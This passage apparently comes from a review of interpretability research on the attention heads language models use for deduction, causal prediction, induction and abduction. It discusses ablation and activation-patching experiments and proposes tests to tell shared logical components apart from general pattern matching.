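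Maltoni and Ferrara inspected the model without ablating anything. The model has only one attention head per layer, so removing a head would certainly ruin the answer and reveal little. Blocking individual attention links would be a better test, because it could show whether the model needs each link for the step Maltoni and Ferrara assign to it.

One of their models also learned a shortcut. In an early version of the data, problems with the answer "no" contained one more distinct letter than problems with the answer "yes". A two-layer model trained to answer immediately did well by counting letters, and they found no induction heads in it. After they removed this clue, even a six-layer model trained on 150,000 examples only memorised its training problems and did little better than guessing on new ones. The letter syllogisms used with GPT-2 Medium contain a similar clue, because the right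 answer is always the term mentioned once.

### A logical operation or general matching

When the same heads matter for different kinds of reasoning, they might perform a logical operation common to both, or they might match and copy words in almost any text. Maltoni and Ferrara's model shows that the same head can do both. Its head matches letters only with letters at the *start* of a rule, which it can identify by position, so "A implies B" and "C implies B" don't lead the model from A to C. The matching follows the direction of the implications, which in this task amounts to deduction.

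To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter therefore needs to know both whether the matching occurs and what limits it. This requires prompts that differ only in their logic, for example by swapping "all" and "some".

Most of the evidence so far suggests that the shared components do general matching. In GPT-2 Medium, heads from the syllogism circuit also help the model find names and complete dates. The three tasks that Hanna and colleagues found to overlap involve retrieval more than inference. Nguyen and colleagues' deduction heads also mattered for questions about general knowledge. The best candidates for components that do something more logical are the heads in Gemma-2-27B that attend to "and" and "or", and the true and false heads in Vicuna-33B. Nobody has yet shown that either group is necessary for a second kind of reasoning.

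Ablation cannot show whether two tasks use a head in the same way, because they can need it for different reasons. An experimenter could test this by transferring the head's activity from one task to the other. Suppose a head seems to signal that a conclusion follows. The experimenter could replace its output on an invalid "if" argument with its output on a valid syllogism that uses the same letters. If this moved the model's verdict towards "valid", and output from an invalid syllogism did not, the head would carry a signal of validity that the model uses in both tasks. A head that only copied letters would not have that effect, since the letters would be the same in every case.

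### Predicting everyday events

Much reasoning does not involve explicit rules. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios that require knowledge of causes. In one, coffee is on a table and somebody turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When the coffee was replaced with stew, also on the table, fewer than 1% answered correctly.

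People were right 71% of the time on the main set of problems. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose pattern of answers was closest to theirs, was right 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, but their patterns of answers were less like people's.

To classify attention heads, Studdiford and Lupyan changed each problem in two ways. Changing the relation, such as replacing "north" with "south", should change the answer, while changing only the content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, should not. They made three changes of each kind per problem and patched each head's activity from the altered problem into the original. They classified a head as abstraction-sensitive if patching it affected the answer more after a change of relation, and as content-sensitive if the effect was larger after a change of content.

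They then set the most sensitive heads of each kind to zero and compared the results with those for random heads. In Gemma-4-12B, removing content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the agreement between the model's answers and people's, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. The same overall pattern held across 15 models. Removing content-sensitive heads also harmed accuracy more than the other removals did, but the evidence was much weaker.

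Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models' human-like answers come from matching patterns. The behavioural results support this well, but the ablations have another possible explanation. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, and the random heads came from the whole model. Damage to an early layer affects everything after it, so differences in depth could produce the same order of results. Choosing random heads from matching layers would help rule this out. Replacing the heads' outputs with values from other prompts instead of zeros would also be useful.

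The study does not address whether the same heads matter for deduction, but its two groups of heads would be ideal for finding out. An experimenter could remove each group and measure how well the model completes letter syllogisms. If the content-sensitive heads mattered only for everyday scenarios and the abstraction-sensitive heads only for syllogisms, this double dissociation would be strong evidence that the two abilities use different components. If removing the content-sensitive heads harmed performance on both tasks, those heads would probably do something more basic than recognising familiar situations.

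### Induction and abduction

Logicians often distinguish deduction from two kinds of reasoning whose conclusions are not certain. Induction infers a general rule from cases. Abduction infers an explanation from an observation. All three can involve the same rule:

| Kind | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | If the router is off, pages don't load. The router is off. | Pages don't load. |
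| Induction | On ten evenings the router was off, and pages didn't load. | If the router is off, pages don't load. |
| Abduction | If the router is off, pages don't load. Pages don't load. | The router may be off. |

Induction heads only match and copy, so despite their name they are not evidence about inductive reasoning. The patterns of repeated words that Zhang and colleagues used come closer to a general rule. The small network is also suggestive, because learning to infer numerical rules, a kind of induction, enabled it to rank new items, which resembles deduction. Neither result identifies components that both induction and deduction need.

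In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on abduction in language models up to February 2026. They divide abduction into two stages, generating possible explanations and selecting the best one, and note that studies use the word for either stage or both. They found little work on the mechanisms of abduction and call for research on the circuits that distinguish it from other kinds of inference. The comparison of deduction, induction and abduction within one model is still missing.

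Abduction would be especially informative because it allows an inference that deduction forbids. A doesn't follow from "If A then C" and C, but it is a reasonable explanation of C. An experimenter could give a model the same rule and fact twice, changing only the question, and ask once what *must* be true and once what might explain C.

The circuit that Hong and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B suggests a way to test whether deduction and abduction share components. Both have to find the rule that ends in C, so removing the circuit's rule-locating heads would probably harm both, but that would only show that both involve finding the rule. Deduction then has to check whether the facts state that A is true, while abduction can propose A without that fact. If removing the fact-processing heads made the model treat A as certain when asked what must be true, but left its explanations intact, those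 heads would help to separate what follows from what is merely plausible.
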